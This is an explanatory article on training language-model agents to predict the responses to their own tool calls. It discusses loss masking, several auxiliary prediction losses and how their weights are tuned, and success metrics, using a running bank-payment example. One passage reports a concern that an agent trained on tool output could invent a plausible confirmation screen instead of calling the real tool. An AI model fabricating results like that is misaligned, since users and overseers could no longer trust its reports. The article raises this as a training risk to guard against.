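# Training language models to predict the outcomes of their own tool calls

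## Tool calls, their responses, and what a model can learn to predict

A language model agent is a language model connected to software it can operate. The model makes tool calls by writing structured requests, such as function calls, shell commands, searches or clicks. A program outside the model executes each request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before it continues writing. These agents edit code, query databases, fill in web forms and move money.

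Each tool call returns a small piece of evidence about how the outside world responds to the model's action. Standard training uses that evidence only as context for the model's next step. Since mid-2025, several research groups have also trained the same model to predict the response, so that it learns what its actions lead to while it learns how to act. They disagree about how much this helps, and about why it helps when it does.

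Suppose an agent can use a bank's payment tool, and a user asks it to pay €900 in rent from either of two accounts. The checking account holds €640 and the savings account €2,000, but the agent doesn't know either balance at first.

| Part of the transcript | Source of the text | Does standard training teach the model to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The request to pay the rent | User | No |
| `pay(account="checking", to="landlord", amount=900)` | Model | Yes |
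| `Error: insufficient funds. Balance: 640.00` | Environment | No |
| `pay(account="savings", to="landlord", amount=900)` | Model | Yes |
| `Paid. Confirmation 7731. Balance: 1100.00` | Environment | No |
| A closing message to the user about the payment | Model | Yes |

The environment is whatever receives the call and responds to it, here the bank's software and its records. The text that comes back is an observation, whether it is a proper result, an error message or a web page. A full transcript is a trajectory, or a rollout when the model has just produced it during training. Real trajectories also contain the model's reasoning before each call, which counts as the model's own text. Researchers call the model the policy when they refer to its role of choosing actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the policy as a mapping from the task and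 the history so far to probabilities over the next action.

### Imitation and reward

Developers mostly use two methods to turn a language model into an agent. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce a given text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that follows in the text. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. A token contributes 0.69 if the model gave it a 50% chance and 4.6 if the model gave it a 1% chance. For agents, the texts are often transcripts from a stronger model.

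In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself instead of copying text. A program checks the end result, and the attempt receives a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. A similar check on the rent payment would test whether the landlord had received €900 exactly once.

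Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to learn from such rewards. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's score. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

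If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happened to most groups in *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 31-billion-parameter model to write database queries. Typically, only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups tried at each training step had both successes and failures. The discarded attempts still contained many database responses.

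### The loss mask and the reasons for it

Both methods need a loss mask, which has a 1 for each token in the transcript that the training loss applies to and a 0 for every other token. The mask is usually 1 for the model's reasoning, calls and messages and 0 for everything else. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) states this as a rule, "never train on tokens the model didn't write".

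A masked observation stays in the model's context. The model still reads "insufficient funds" before it turns to the savings account, but training never scores it on predicting that refusal. Masking also saves little computation. The trainer runs the whole transcript through the model once, as *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes, and this produces a prediction at every position, including those in observations. The trainer then keeps the predictions at the model's own tokens and discards the rest, which can be a large share. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 710 million tokens of terminal transcripts, of which about 45%, or some 320 million, were observations.

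The most common argument for the mask is that a reward should credit or blame the model's choices, and the model did not choose the bank's reply. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, mask the output of a code interpreter so that updates come from the agent's own actions. *VerlTool* (2025) adds that observation tokens are off-policy, meaning that they come from a source other than the model in training, and that this can destabilise learning. *Selective Rollout* describes this instability as large spikes in the gradient, which determines how far each update moves the model's parameters, when the environment emits unexpected text.

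Suppose an attempt at the rent payment fails and so gets a negative score. Without a mask, the update would lower the probability of "insufficient funds" after an overdraft, even though the bank does return that message, and the model would learn to expect the wrong reply.

Kakkar and colleagues worry about memorisation too. Their tools return raw database rows, and a model trained to predict those rows would be rewarded for memorising particular databases. They write that the mask also guards against leakage between training and test data. In the rent transcript, the balance of 640.00 and the confirmation number 7731 are facts about one customer on one day, so memorising them would not help the model with the next customer.

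Verma fears that an agent that has learned to produce tool output may invent a plausible confirmation screen instead of calling the tool and reading the real one. The training loss keeps falling when this happens, so the dashboard shows no sign of the problem.

The authorship argument is a good reason not to apply the reward to observation tokens. It is much weaker against a separate prediction loss, which raises the probability of the true response whether or not the attempt succeeded. Memorisation and invention are still concerns with such a loss. How serious invention is depends partly on the surrounding software. In *VerlTool*, every call ends with a stop marker and the tool then takes over, so the model cannot continue with a made-up reply, though it could still make up a result in its reasoning. The mask assumes that reading feedback is useful but learning to predict it is not. Zhang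 and colleagues remark that this assumption has rarely been tested, and they are among those who have since removed the mask on purpose.

### Label, response or state

A trainer who wants the model to predict what a call will do could mean at least three things by that.

The simplest target is a label of success or failure. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) train one model both to write function calls and to predict their results. They describe the result as the next "state" of the environment, but in their experiments it is only a pass or an error from the checker of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. Such a label is easy to score and act on, but it leaves out why the call failed. "Success" could also mean either that the call ran or that it was right, and these differ when a €900 payment goes to the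 wrong person without an error.

The literal text of the response is a richer target. Zhang and colleagues use terminal output word for word, as does *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), which adds the prediction task to reinforcement learning. In the rent example, the text includes the reason for the refusal and the balance, but also material that no model could predict, such as the confirmation number. The problem is worse for web pages. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a page can run to thousands of tokens, while a typical click changes only a handful of its elements. Some researchers therefore train models to predict only a description of the change.

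The third candidate is the hidden state of the environment. Zhu sets out the standard formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state *s*. An action moves it to a new state *s′*, with probabilities that depend on *s* and the action, and *s′* gives rise to the observation *o*. The agent sees *o* but not *s′*. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file changes the state but may produce no informative output. Shrivastava and colleagues call terminal output a lossy projection of the machine's state, since it shows printed results, errors and exit codes but not the full file system or every running process. An ordinary log of an agent's calls does not record the state, so to train a model to predict it directly, someone with access to the bank's records would have to supply the targets.

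The three are easy to confuse because they agree in the rent transcript. They would differ if the connection dropped during the second call, after the bank had debited the savings account and credited the landlord but before the confirmation arrived.

| What happens | Label | Response text | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account is too low | Failure | `Error: insufficient funds. Balance: 640.00` | No money has moved |
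| Savings payment goes through | Success | `Paid. Confirmation 7731. Balance: 1100.00` | €900 has moved |
| Savings payment goes through, confirmation is lost | Failure by the response, success by the bank's records | `Error: request timed out` | €900 has moved |
| Request is lost on the way to the bank | Failure | `Error: request timed out` | No money has moved |

An agent that assumes the timeout means the payment failed will try again and pay the rent twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) use almost the same example in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. They write a tool call as (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*), where *a* is the action, *r* is the response, and *S* and *S′* are the true states before and after the call. A call is atomic when *r* accurately encodes the change from *S* to *S′*, and they argue that calls to many real tools are not atomic.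 Besides timeouts, they list updates that are slow to become visible, compound requests that return a success code but complete only in part, and actions that fail because another process has changed the record in the meantime.

A model could learn little from the text of the timed-out call's response alone. The reply is identical in the last two rows, so even a model that predicted it perfectly would not need to tell them apart. But if the agent next asks for the savings balance, the answer will be either 1,100 or 2,000, and to predict it well the model has to estimate whether the payment went through. Shrivastava and colleagues argue more generally that predicting terminal output well requires the policy to track the hidden consequences of its commands. This seems right to the extent that later calls expose those consequences, but the loss does not reward tracking consequences that no later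 call reveals. Mansoor and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and have the surrounding software check the bank's records before any retry.

### One model or two

A world model is a model of how an environment responds to actions. Li and colleagues define a text version that takes what the agent can see and a candidate action, and returns a written description of the state that would follow. The term covers two approaches. The first trains a separate model to simulate the environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, presents a language model that simulates seven categories of interactive environment so that other agents can practise in them. The second trains the policy itself to make the predictions, using the same parameters for acting and predicting. Training a model to predict the outcomes of its own tool calls takes the second approach.

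One network can both make tool calls and predict their results because both tasks consist of generating text from the text that precedes it. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, the model π produces a call *y* from π(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the user's request, and predicts the result *z* from π(*z* | *x*, *y*).

Prediction errors do more harm in a simulator than in a policy that is learning to predict its own tool calls. A simulator's output becomes part of the history that the practising agent reads. If the simulator wrongly approves an overdraft, the agent continues from a situation that no real bank would allow, and later predictions build on the error. When a policy mispredicts a logged or live call during training, the error only adds to its loss, because the bank's true response is what enters its context. Predictions far too poor for running a simulation might therefore still be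 of some use in training a policy.

### Counting success over repeated attempts

Models sample their output, so the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Two measures account for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and each has a 60% chance of success, pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. Pass^3 is 0.6³, or 21.6%, by the formula that *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives for independent trials.

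In practice, evaluators don't know the true success rate, 60% in this example, so they run each task a fixed number of times and count the successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, uses 20 runs on each of 507 tasks. If three of five runs succeed, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Nine pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%, and three contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%.

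Agents with the same average score on a benchmark can differ in how consistently they solve each task. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on both pass@*k* and pass^*k* at every *k*. An agent with a 50% chance of solving every task on each attempt also scores 50% on single attempts, but its pass@4 is about 94% and its pass^4 about 6%.

The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded without harm. A programmer with a test suite can run ten candidate patches and keep the one that works, so pass@k is suitable. Guo and colleagues point out that nobody can make *k* payments and be satisfied that one of them was correct. For tools of that kind, pass^k is the better measure. In training, pass@k is also useful because a model trained with GRPO cannot learn from a task on which every attempt fails.

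Training can change pass@k and single-attempt accuracy by quite different amounts. In the database work of Kakkar and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@16 from 76.9% to 81.3% but single-attempt accuracy only from 71.2% to 72.7%. Reinforcement learning from the same starting model raised single-attempt accuracy further, to 73.7%, but pass@16 only to 77.2%. A prediction loss that led an agent to try a wider range of commands could likewise raise pass@k without making the agent any safer to trust with a single payment.

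## From logged calls to a training loss

Any software that executes tool calls can log them. A log entry that holds the conversation up to the call, the call itself and the response is a complete training example. The response from the environment serves as the label, so nobody has to write one. The rent payment yields two training examples.

| What the model reads first | The call | What the model learns to predict |
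|---|---|---|
| The request to pay the rent | `pay(account="checking", to="landlord", amount=900)` | `Error: insufficient funds. Balance: 640.00` |
| The request, the first call and its error | `pay(account="savings", to="landlord", amount=900)` | `Paid. Confirmation 7731. Balance: 1100.00` |

Guo and colleagues build their examples this way for DyMo (dynamics modelling), their method for predicting whether a function call will pass. They cut the records of their earlier benchmark tests into triplets of prompt, call and result. In one triplet, a user asks for the humidity in Miami over the next 7 days, the model calls a forecasting function with `days` set to 7, and the result is a forecast. Another has the same prompt but sets `days` to −7, and the result is an error message saying the value must be a positive integer. Each result starts with a marker for pass or error, followed by the text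 of the response. When Guo and colleagues later use the model's predictions, they read only the marker. This is sensible because the successful response also contains humidity figures that no model could work out from the call.

Failed calls, such as a request for a forecast for −7 days, are valuable in such data. DyMo uses two separate datasets so that the model can learn what errors these calls cause without learning to make them. One dataset pairs prompts with correct calls and trains the model to write calls. The other consists of the triplets, where a bad call is only part of the input from which the model predicts the error.

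Guo and colleagues suggest that the run logs software has accumulated over decades are a largely untapped source of such data. That may be optimistic, because their own logs came from benchmark tests, which record the user's request alongside each call. A bank's server would normally log the payment and the response but not the conversation that led to them, so developers would have to reconstruct the prompt or train without it.

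The trainer also has to decide how much history to include. *TAPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method with a prediction loss, defines the task as predicting the next observation from the current observation and the action alone. This is enough when the current observation describes the whole situation, but it would fail after the timeout described earlier. If the agent next requests the savings balance, the current observation is `Error: request timed out`, which contains neither the old balance nor the payment amount. A model given the full transcript can at least narrow the answer to 1,100 or 2,000.

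### Losses for logged data

DyMo's supervised stage uses cross-entropy twice. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for the call and *z* for the result, the losses for a single example are:

Call loss = −Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Result loss = −Σₜ log π(*z*ₜ | *x*, *y*, *z*₁ … *z*ₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model's probability, and *t* indexes the tokens of the call or the result. The call loss is the ordinary SFT loss. The result loss has the same form, but the call is now to the right of the bar, as part of the model's input. Guo and colleagues sum each loss over its own dataset and train on the two datasets combined. Their formulas don't weight the two losses, so the balance between them depends on the number and length of the examples of each kind.

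Zhang and colleagues leave the transcript in one piece. Their method, ActObs, removes the mask from the observations and applies a single loss to the whole trajectory:

Loss = −(Σ log *p*(action tokens) + λ Σ log *p*(observation tokens)) / (*A* + λ*O*)

*A* and *O* are the numbers of action and observation tokens. Action tokens include everything the model writes, including its reasoning. The model predicts each token from all the tokens before it. The weight λ sets how much an observation token counts relative to an action token. Setting λ = 0 removes the observation terms and leaves ordinary SFT. Zhang and colleagues use λ = 1 by default, which gives both kinds of token equal weight. The user's prompt is masked in both cases.

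The denominator keeps the loss on the same scale as λ changes, but it also means that giving prediction more weight gives imitation less. Take a trajectory with 550 action tokens and 450 observation tokens, about the proportion in the paper's data. At λ = 1, observations carry 45% of the weight and actions 55%. The observations' share falls to 17% at λ = 0.25 and 4% at λ = 0.05. Compared with ordinary SFT, ActObs therefore changes two things at once: it trains the model to predict responses, and it gives each token of the expert's actions less weight.

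ActObs also doesn't separate good calls from bad ones, as DyMo does. If a logged agent tries the checking account first and the bank refuses, training on the whole transcript teaches the model to predict the refusal, but also to make the same attempt. Ordinary SFT on that transcript also teaches the model to make the failed call. A trainer could combine ActObs and DyMo by masking the failed call in the loss and keeping its response as a target.

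Building the mask for any loss requires knowing who wrote each token. Verma recommends checking this for every token and warns of a masking bug that silently ruins an SFT run.

### Adding prediction to reinforcement learning

Logged data is usually off-policy, since a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model made the calls. In reinforcement learning, the targets are on-policy because they come from what the current model has just done, and they change as its behaviour changes.

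During reinforcement learning, DyMo's model samples two calls for each prompt, and the environment executes both. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out scores each call against the other, and a cross-entropy loss trains the model to predict both real results. As the model improves, its calls fail less often, so the training data might contain nine passes for every error. Guo and colleagues blame this imbalance for some of their model's wrong predictions and suggest adding more failed examples.

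ECHO, the method of Shrivastava and colleagues, handles trajectories with many calls:

ECHO loss = GRPO loss on action tokens + λ × environment loss

Environment loss = −(1/*O*) Σ log *p*(selected observation tokens)

The GRPO loss is the same as in ordinary training. The environment loss is the cross-entropy on the terminal's output, divided by the total length of the observations. It is added to the GRPO loss, so raising λ does not reduce the weight of the GRPO loss, as it would in ActObs.

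Both parts of the loss use the same forward pass, which already produces a prediction at every position in the transcript. ECHO computes the GRPO loss from the probabilities at the action positions and the environment loss from those at the observation positions, and adds the two losses. One backward pass then computes the gradient for updating the parameters.

Causal attention lets each position in a language model draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the model can't use a call's result to predict the call. When the trainer computes the loss on `pay(account="checking", ...)`, the bank's refusal is already in the sequence, a few tokens later. The probabilities for the call's tokens are still exactly the same as they would be if a confirmation or nothing at all came next. The predictions for the refusal's tokens do depend on the call, as they should.

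This separation holds only within one pass. The environment loss changes parameters that the model also uses to choose its calls, so after the update it may act differently. Shrivastava and colleagues intend this, hoping that learning which responses follow which commands will help the model judge better which commands are worth trying.

### Masking as a weight of zero

Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026), a report by an AI company on its own experiments with ECHO, describes the combination in a way that makes it easy to implement. The score that GRPO gives an attempt is known as its advantage. Leaving aside some corrections, the update follows

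Σₜ *w*ₜ ∇ log *p*(*x*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is a token of the transcript, *w*ₜ is its weight, and ∇ log *p* is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. For the model's own tokens, *w*ₜ is the advantage. A mask is the same as an advantage of zero, because a token with zero weight contributes nothing to the sum. And if *w*ₜ is some positive constant α, the sum is α times the update that SFT would make on those tokens. To add prediction, a trainer only has to replace the zeros at the observation positions with α.

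The group of 16 attempts from the previous section, four of which succeed, shows what this does. Here α is 0.05.

| Weight on | Successful attempt | Failed attempt | Any attempt, if all 16 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own tokens | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Observation tokens, masked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observation tokens, with prediction | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Since α is always positive, training on a failed attempt does not make the true response less likely. The main benefit, shown in the last column, is that a group that gives GRPO no learning signal still trains the model to predict. This benefit disappears if the trainer discards such groups to save time. Prime Intellect filters them out, so its runs don't learn from the responses in them.

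Prime Intellect drops the parts of GRPO that don't apply to observation tokens, including the importance ratio. GRPO needs this ratio because a slightly older copy of the model usually generated the rollout. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to prevent large jumps. The bank's reply doesn't need this correction because no copy of the model generated it.

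The way the trainer averages over tokens can matter as much as α. The sample code in Wolfe's *Agentic World Models* takes one average over all tokens of an attempt. Suppose a failed attempt has 300 action tokens with weight −0.58 and 2,700 observation tokens with weight 0.05. The action weights add up to 174 in size and the observation weights to 135, so the two tasks count almost equally despite the small α. Prime Intellect averages over each kind of token separately so that the more numerous kind does not outweigh the other. In this example, the average weights would be 0.58 in size for actions and 0.05 for observations.

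For this reason, weights from different studies are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues use a weight of 1 in supervised training. Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values from 0.001 to 0.2 and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked. Their main text gives 0.05 for all reported experiments, but their appendix lists 0.02 for the model trained with SFT first. Below 0.01, the environment loss could fluctuate or even rise. At 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2, some runs ended up producing commands whose output was predictable but useless.

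That collapse is a little puzzling, because the environment loss doesn't directly reward choosing predictable commands. It treats the rollout as fixed text and only adjusts the predictions. More likely, large updates for prediction disturb the policy through the shared parameters, and nothing in the environment loss corrects this.

### Which tokens to predict

ECHO trains the model on what comes back after a command, but Shrivastava and colleagues leave out warnings from the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the terminal. The harness puts a warning at the start of the observation if it cannot parse a call or if the call breaks the format rules. Fixed rules generate these warnings, so the model soon learns to predict them and has almost nothing more to learn from them. Cross-entropy on warning tokens fell from about 5.6 to below 0.05 within roughly 60 training steps,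 which means that the typical probability of the true token rose from about 0.4% to over 95%.

Terminal output levelled off at a cross-entropy of 0.05 to 0.10. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the remaining error to details that vary from run to run, such as file names and byte counts, and say that this output kept providing a useful gradient. The gap between terminal output and the warnings is smaller than their argument suggests, since 0.05 to 0.10 also corresponds to typical probabilities of 90% to 95%. Including the warnings would probably have been more wasteful than harmful. It is also unclear how much of the remaining error on terminal output is worth trying to reduce, if it comes from details the model cannot know.

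Prime Intellect chooses which tools' outputs the model trains to predict. In one of its environments, an agent writes programs in Forth, a language that models know poorly, and has tools to compile code, run it and search the documentation. The company compares training on the output of the two code tools with training on the output of all three. A model that understands Forth can work out what a program will print, but it would have to memorise a documentation page to predict its wording. Prime Intellect expected prediction to help most when responses are complex but predictable without memorisation.

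A filter can also drop parts of a single response. Zhang and colleagues tried removing echoed commands, repeated lines and standard scaffolding before training, but got better results with the complete output. *Antares* (2026), which trains models to locate security flaws in code repositories, replaces token prediction with an objective on the model's internal representations, so that the model does not fit the wording of particular repositories.

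Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate filter in *Model What Matters*. They split each observation into units, such as sentences or product listings. They show the model each unit alone, in place of the full observation, and measure the probability it assigns to its actual next response. Only units that score well above the average for their observation become targets. After the bank's refusal, the next response is to try the savings account. The phrase "insufficient funds" would probably be kept as a target because it makes that response more likely.

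However, the filter can select text that is relevant but unpredictable. If the agent's closing message repeats the confirmation number, the unit containing `7731` supports that message very strongly, so the filter would select a random number as a target. The filter also scores units against the model's next response even when that response is a mistake. If the agent overlooks an important line, that line will tend to score low, and the model will not learn to predict it.

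### Random text and a different loss

Cross-entropy handles random text poorly because it gives the largest penalty to the tokens the model finds least likely. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PaW. Like ECHO, PaW adds a prediction loss to reinforcement learning, but it differs in which calls it uses, how it measures error and how it sets the loss's weight.

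PaW first selects calls by how uncertain the model was when it made them. It measures this uncertainty as the average negative log probability of the call's tokens, which estimates what Lu and colleagues call action entropy. The average is 0.02 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.98, and 0.69 if it gave every token 0.5. PaW ranks all calls in the current update and trains on the responses to the top 75%. The rationale is that an uncertain call marks a real decision, so the response to it is more informative than the response to a routine call. But the ranking does not depend on the response. If the agent makes a payment confidently and the bank unexpectedly refuses it, that call could be discarded, even though an agent should learn from exactly this kind of event.

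The change to the loss is the most interesting of the three. For a token to which the model gave probability *p*, cross-entropy is −log *p*. PaW uses the absolute error 1 − *p* instead. The difference shows up in the gradient with respect to the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Raising the logit slightly changes *p* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). The gradients therefore have these sizes:

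Cross-entropy: (1/*p*) × *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

Absolute error: 1 × *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)

As *p* approaches zero, the cross-entropy gradient approaches its maximum of 1, while the absolute-error gradient approaches zero. PaW also clips the loss by dropping every token whose probability is already above 0.2, on the grounds that raising it further would encourage memorisation.

Suppose the agent has made the second rent payment and the reply is `Paid. Confirmation 7731.` The model gives "Paid" a probability of only 0.15 because it rates another refusal as more likely. It gives "Confirmation" 0.9 because it has learned the bank's format. It gives a piece of the random confirmation number 0.02.

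| Token | Probability | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, absolute error | Gradient, clipped absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Confirmation" | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| "Paid" | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Piece of the random number | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under cross-entropy, the random number receives about 51% of the total gradient, more than "Paid", the word that shows whether the rent went through. With absolute error, the number's share falls to 8%. Clipping then removes "Confirmation", leaving 87% for "Paid" and 13% for the number. The total gradient also shrinks, from 1.93 to 0.15, so a weight of 1 in PaW is much weaker than a weight of 1 on cross-entropy.

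A token may get a low probability because it is random or because the model has something important to learn. PaW does not distinguish between these cases. If the model had given "Paid" a probability of 0.02, PaW would have treated it like the confirmation number. Lu and colleagues checked how often this happens in WebShop, a simulated online shop, by examining 1,000 of the tokens to which a partly trained model gave the lowest probabilities. Of these, 81% were surface noise, mostly product identifiers, and only 0.2% contained information critical to the task. This is good support for the loss on shopping pages, but terminal output and error messages may be different because a surprising line there is more often important.

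Ran and colleagues do the opposite of PaW and give more weight to poorly predicted targets. They multiply the loss on each target by (1 − *q*)^γ, where *q* is the typical probability the model gave to the target's tokens and γ controls how quickly the weight falls as *q* rises. This makes sense only if the earlier filter has already removed the noise. PaW has no such filter and treats low probability as the sign of noise.

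PaW's loss also produces poor forecasts. If the bank refuses 60% of payments in situations that the model cannot tell apart, average cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts a refusal with probability 60%, but average absolute error is lowest at 100%. With clipping at 0.2, any prediction between 20% and 80% incurs no loss, because the predicted probabilities of both possible replies are above the threshold. This may not matter if prediction only serves to shape the policy, but cross-entropy would be better for a developer who wants to act on the predicted probabilities.

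PaW's remaining change is a weight that falls as the agent succeeds. For each group of attempts at the same task, it is

λ = 1 − (average reward / maximum reward)

with a floor of zero. If no attempt in the group succeeds, λ is about 1. If a quarter succeed, it is 0.75, and if all do, it is 0. Prediction therefore counts most where the reward gives the least guidance. The full loss for a group is the usual reinforcement learning loss plus λ times the clipped absolute error on the responses to the selected calls. ECHO keeps its weight constant, but its prediction term also fades during training because the prediction error itself falls. The two schedules can diverge. For an agent that predicts well and still fails, ECHO's term becomes small while PaW's weight stays near 1.

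### What the extra loss costs

None of these reinforcement learning methods needs extra rollouts, which are usually the most resource-intensive part of training an agent. In supervised training, ActObs changes only the mask, so the model processes the same text as before. DyMo needs no new tool calls if the logs exist, but the model has to process its triplets as additional text.

ECHO adds only a sum over probabilities that the trainer has already computed. PaW adds slightly more work. Its agents see only the last two steps of the history in WebShop and in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, so the sequence being trained on does not yet include the response to a call. PaW appends the response, and the model has to process those extra tokens. When Lu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, this added 10.7 seconds (2.1%) to training steps of about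 505 seconds and raised peak memory by 2.4%. The increase would probably be larger with web pages that run to thousands of tokens. The method of Ran and colleagues requires more computation than either, since it has to score the agent's next response once for every unit of every observation. An observation with 20 sentences requires 20 such calculations.

The deployed agent takes the same compute to run as before, because it generates only its own actions. A separate world model, by contrast, has to generate the responses. *ObsSpec* (2026) trains one on rollouts with the same masked cross-entropy and includes the token that ends each observation as a target, so that the model learns to stop there.

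Tuning the weight may well take more computation than the loss. Shrivastava and colleagues report that a full training run took roughly 24 to 48 hours on eight GPUs, so even one more run to test a different λ would use far more computation than PaW's 2%. A weight that suits one model may also not suit another. When Prime Intellect trained the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air at α = 0.05, its performance on Forth began to collapse after about 50 steps, and the company had to start again with a weight ten times smaller.

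## The theoretical case for and against learning to predict outcomes

The extra loss takes little compute, but it can still be useless or harmful. The arguments that it should help all start from information that ordinary training discards, such as failed attempts.

### A signal when every attempt fails

If an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. At a 1% success rate, the chance is 85%. A group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal for GRPO, but it still provides one for a prediction loss.

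This calculation optimistically assumes the same success rate on every task. Suppose the average is still 5%, but the agent succeeds half the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. About 90% of groups then contain no success. With equal success rates, running 64 attempts per task would cut the share of groups with no success from 44% to 4%, using four times the compute, but it would not help on tasks the agent never solves.

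The weakness of the argument is that a signal with more information isn't necessarily more useful for learning the task. At a 5% success rate, the pass or fail result at the end of an attempt carries 0.29 bits of information on average. A random four-digit confirmation number for a rent payment carries 13.3 bits, about 46 times as much, but doesn't help the model learn how to pay the rent.

Let *G* be the gradient of the agent's true success rate, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let *g* be the direction of the prediction update. A small step of size η with weight λ changes the success rate by about ηλ(*G* · *g*). The argument from signal density shows that *g* is not zero, but an improvement also requires *G* · *g* to be positive, meaning that the two directions broadly agree. In a group where every attempt fails, GRPO has no estimate of *G*, so the trainer cannot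 check whether they do.

The best-known precedent is encouraging but mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained agents on Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional games with sparse rewards. Besides playing for reward, the agents learned to make parts of the screen change and to predict whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. These extra tasks shared the agent's vision and memory networks. The tasks, together with extra training of the agent's value estimates on replayed experience, raised its average score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. The agent also matched the best score of an agent without these additions about ten times faster.

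In the same study, agents that also learned to reconstruct the pixels of the screen improved faster at first but finished with lower scores than agents with no extra task. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that reconstruction put too much weight on irrelevant parts of the image. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to cause those changes worked better still. For tool calls, predicting DyMo's pass-or-error marker resembles reward prediction, while predicting a response word for word is closer to the pixel tasks. The analogy is loose, since an agent can reconstruct a screen without knowing what its actions do.

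### Tracking what the next decision depends on

The second argument gives a reason to think the two directions agree. Zhu writes the ideal prediction as an average over everything the agent cannot see. In simplified form:

*p*(response | history, call) = Σ *p*(response | state, call) × *p*(state | history)

The sum runs over the possible hidden states, so to predict well, the model needs good estimates of how likely each state is, given the history. Suppose that the payment went through in 30% of timeouts. After the timeout in the rent example, the best prediction for the savings balance is 1,100 with probability 30% and 2,000 with probability 70%. The agent needs the same 30% estimate to decide whether to pay again immediately or check first.

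Shrivastava and colleagues take the general idea from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, who argued that predicting a text well requires understanding the reality that produced it. For agents, the argument holds only if tool responses depend on the same facts as the next decision and the network stores those facts where the policy can use them.

Either premise can fail. In Zhu's extreme case, a model predicts its own internal summary of the history instead of text. If the summary is always the same constant, prediction is perfect but the summary is useless. Predicting literal text rules out this shortcut because the targets vary, but a network may still keep the features that are easy to predict and lose those that matter for control. The second premise is harder to check. A model might correctly assign a 30% probability to a balance of 1,100 when it requests the balance, yet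 still retry payments after every timeout, because its choice of calls need not depend on the same internal estimate.

### Consequences that experts avoid

Expert demonstrations mostly show what happens when things go right. If the expert always checks the balance before paying, no demonstration contains a refused payment. Zhu warns that the model learns from histories produced by the expert's actions but acts on histories produced by its own. One early mistake can put it in a situation its training didn't cover, where further mistakes are likely. Logs of failed calls cover some of these situations.

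But logs show only what happened after the calls an agent made, not what other calls would have done. If careful agents produced the logs and paid only from accounts that held enough money, nearly every logged payment succeeded, and a model trained on those logs may learn that payments succeed whatever the balance. It would predict well on similar logs but wrongly predict success when a less careful agent was about to pay from an account without enough money.

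In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied cart-pole, a simulated task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. They trained a model of the task's physics on data from an agent's own attempts. The model's predictions quickly got worse on states spread over the whole range of possibilities, because the agent had visited only a small part of that range.

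Training on the model's own calls helps because the data then includes its mistakes, such as a bad payment and the refusal that followed. But as the policy improves, its attempts narrow to familiar calls. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes such narrowness as often acceptable for a single task but a critical problem when the environment changes. The coverage argument is therefore most convincing when the logs contain many kinds of mistakes and the tools' behaviour stays the same.

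### Do good agents need a world model?

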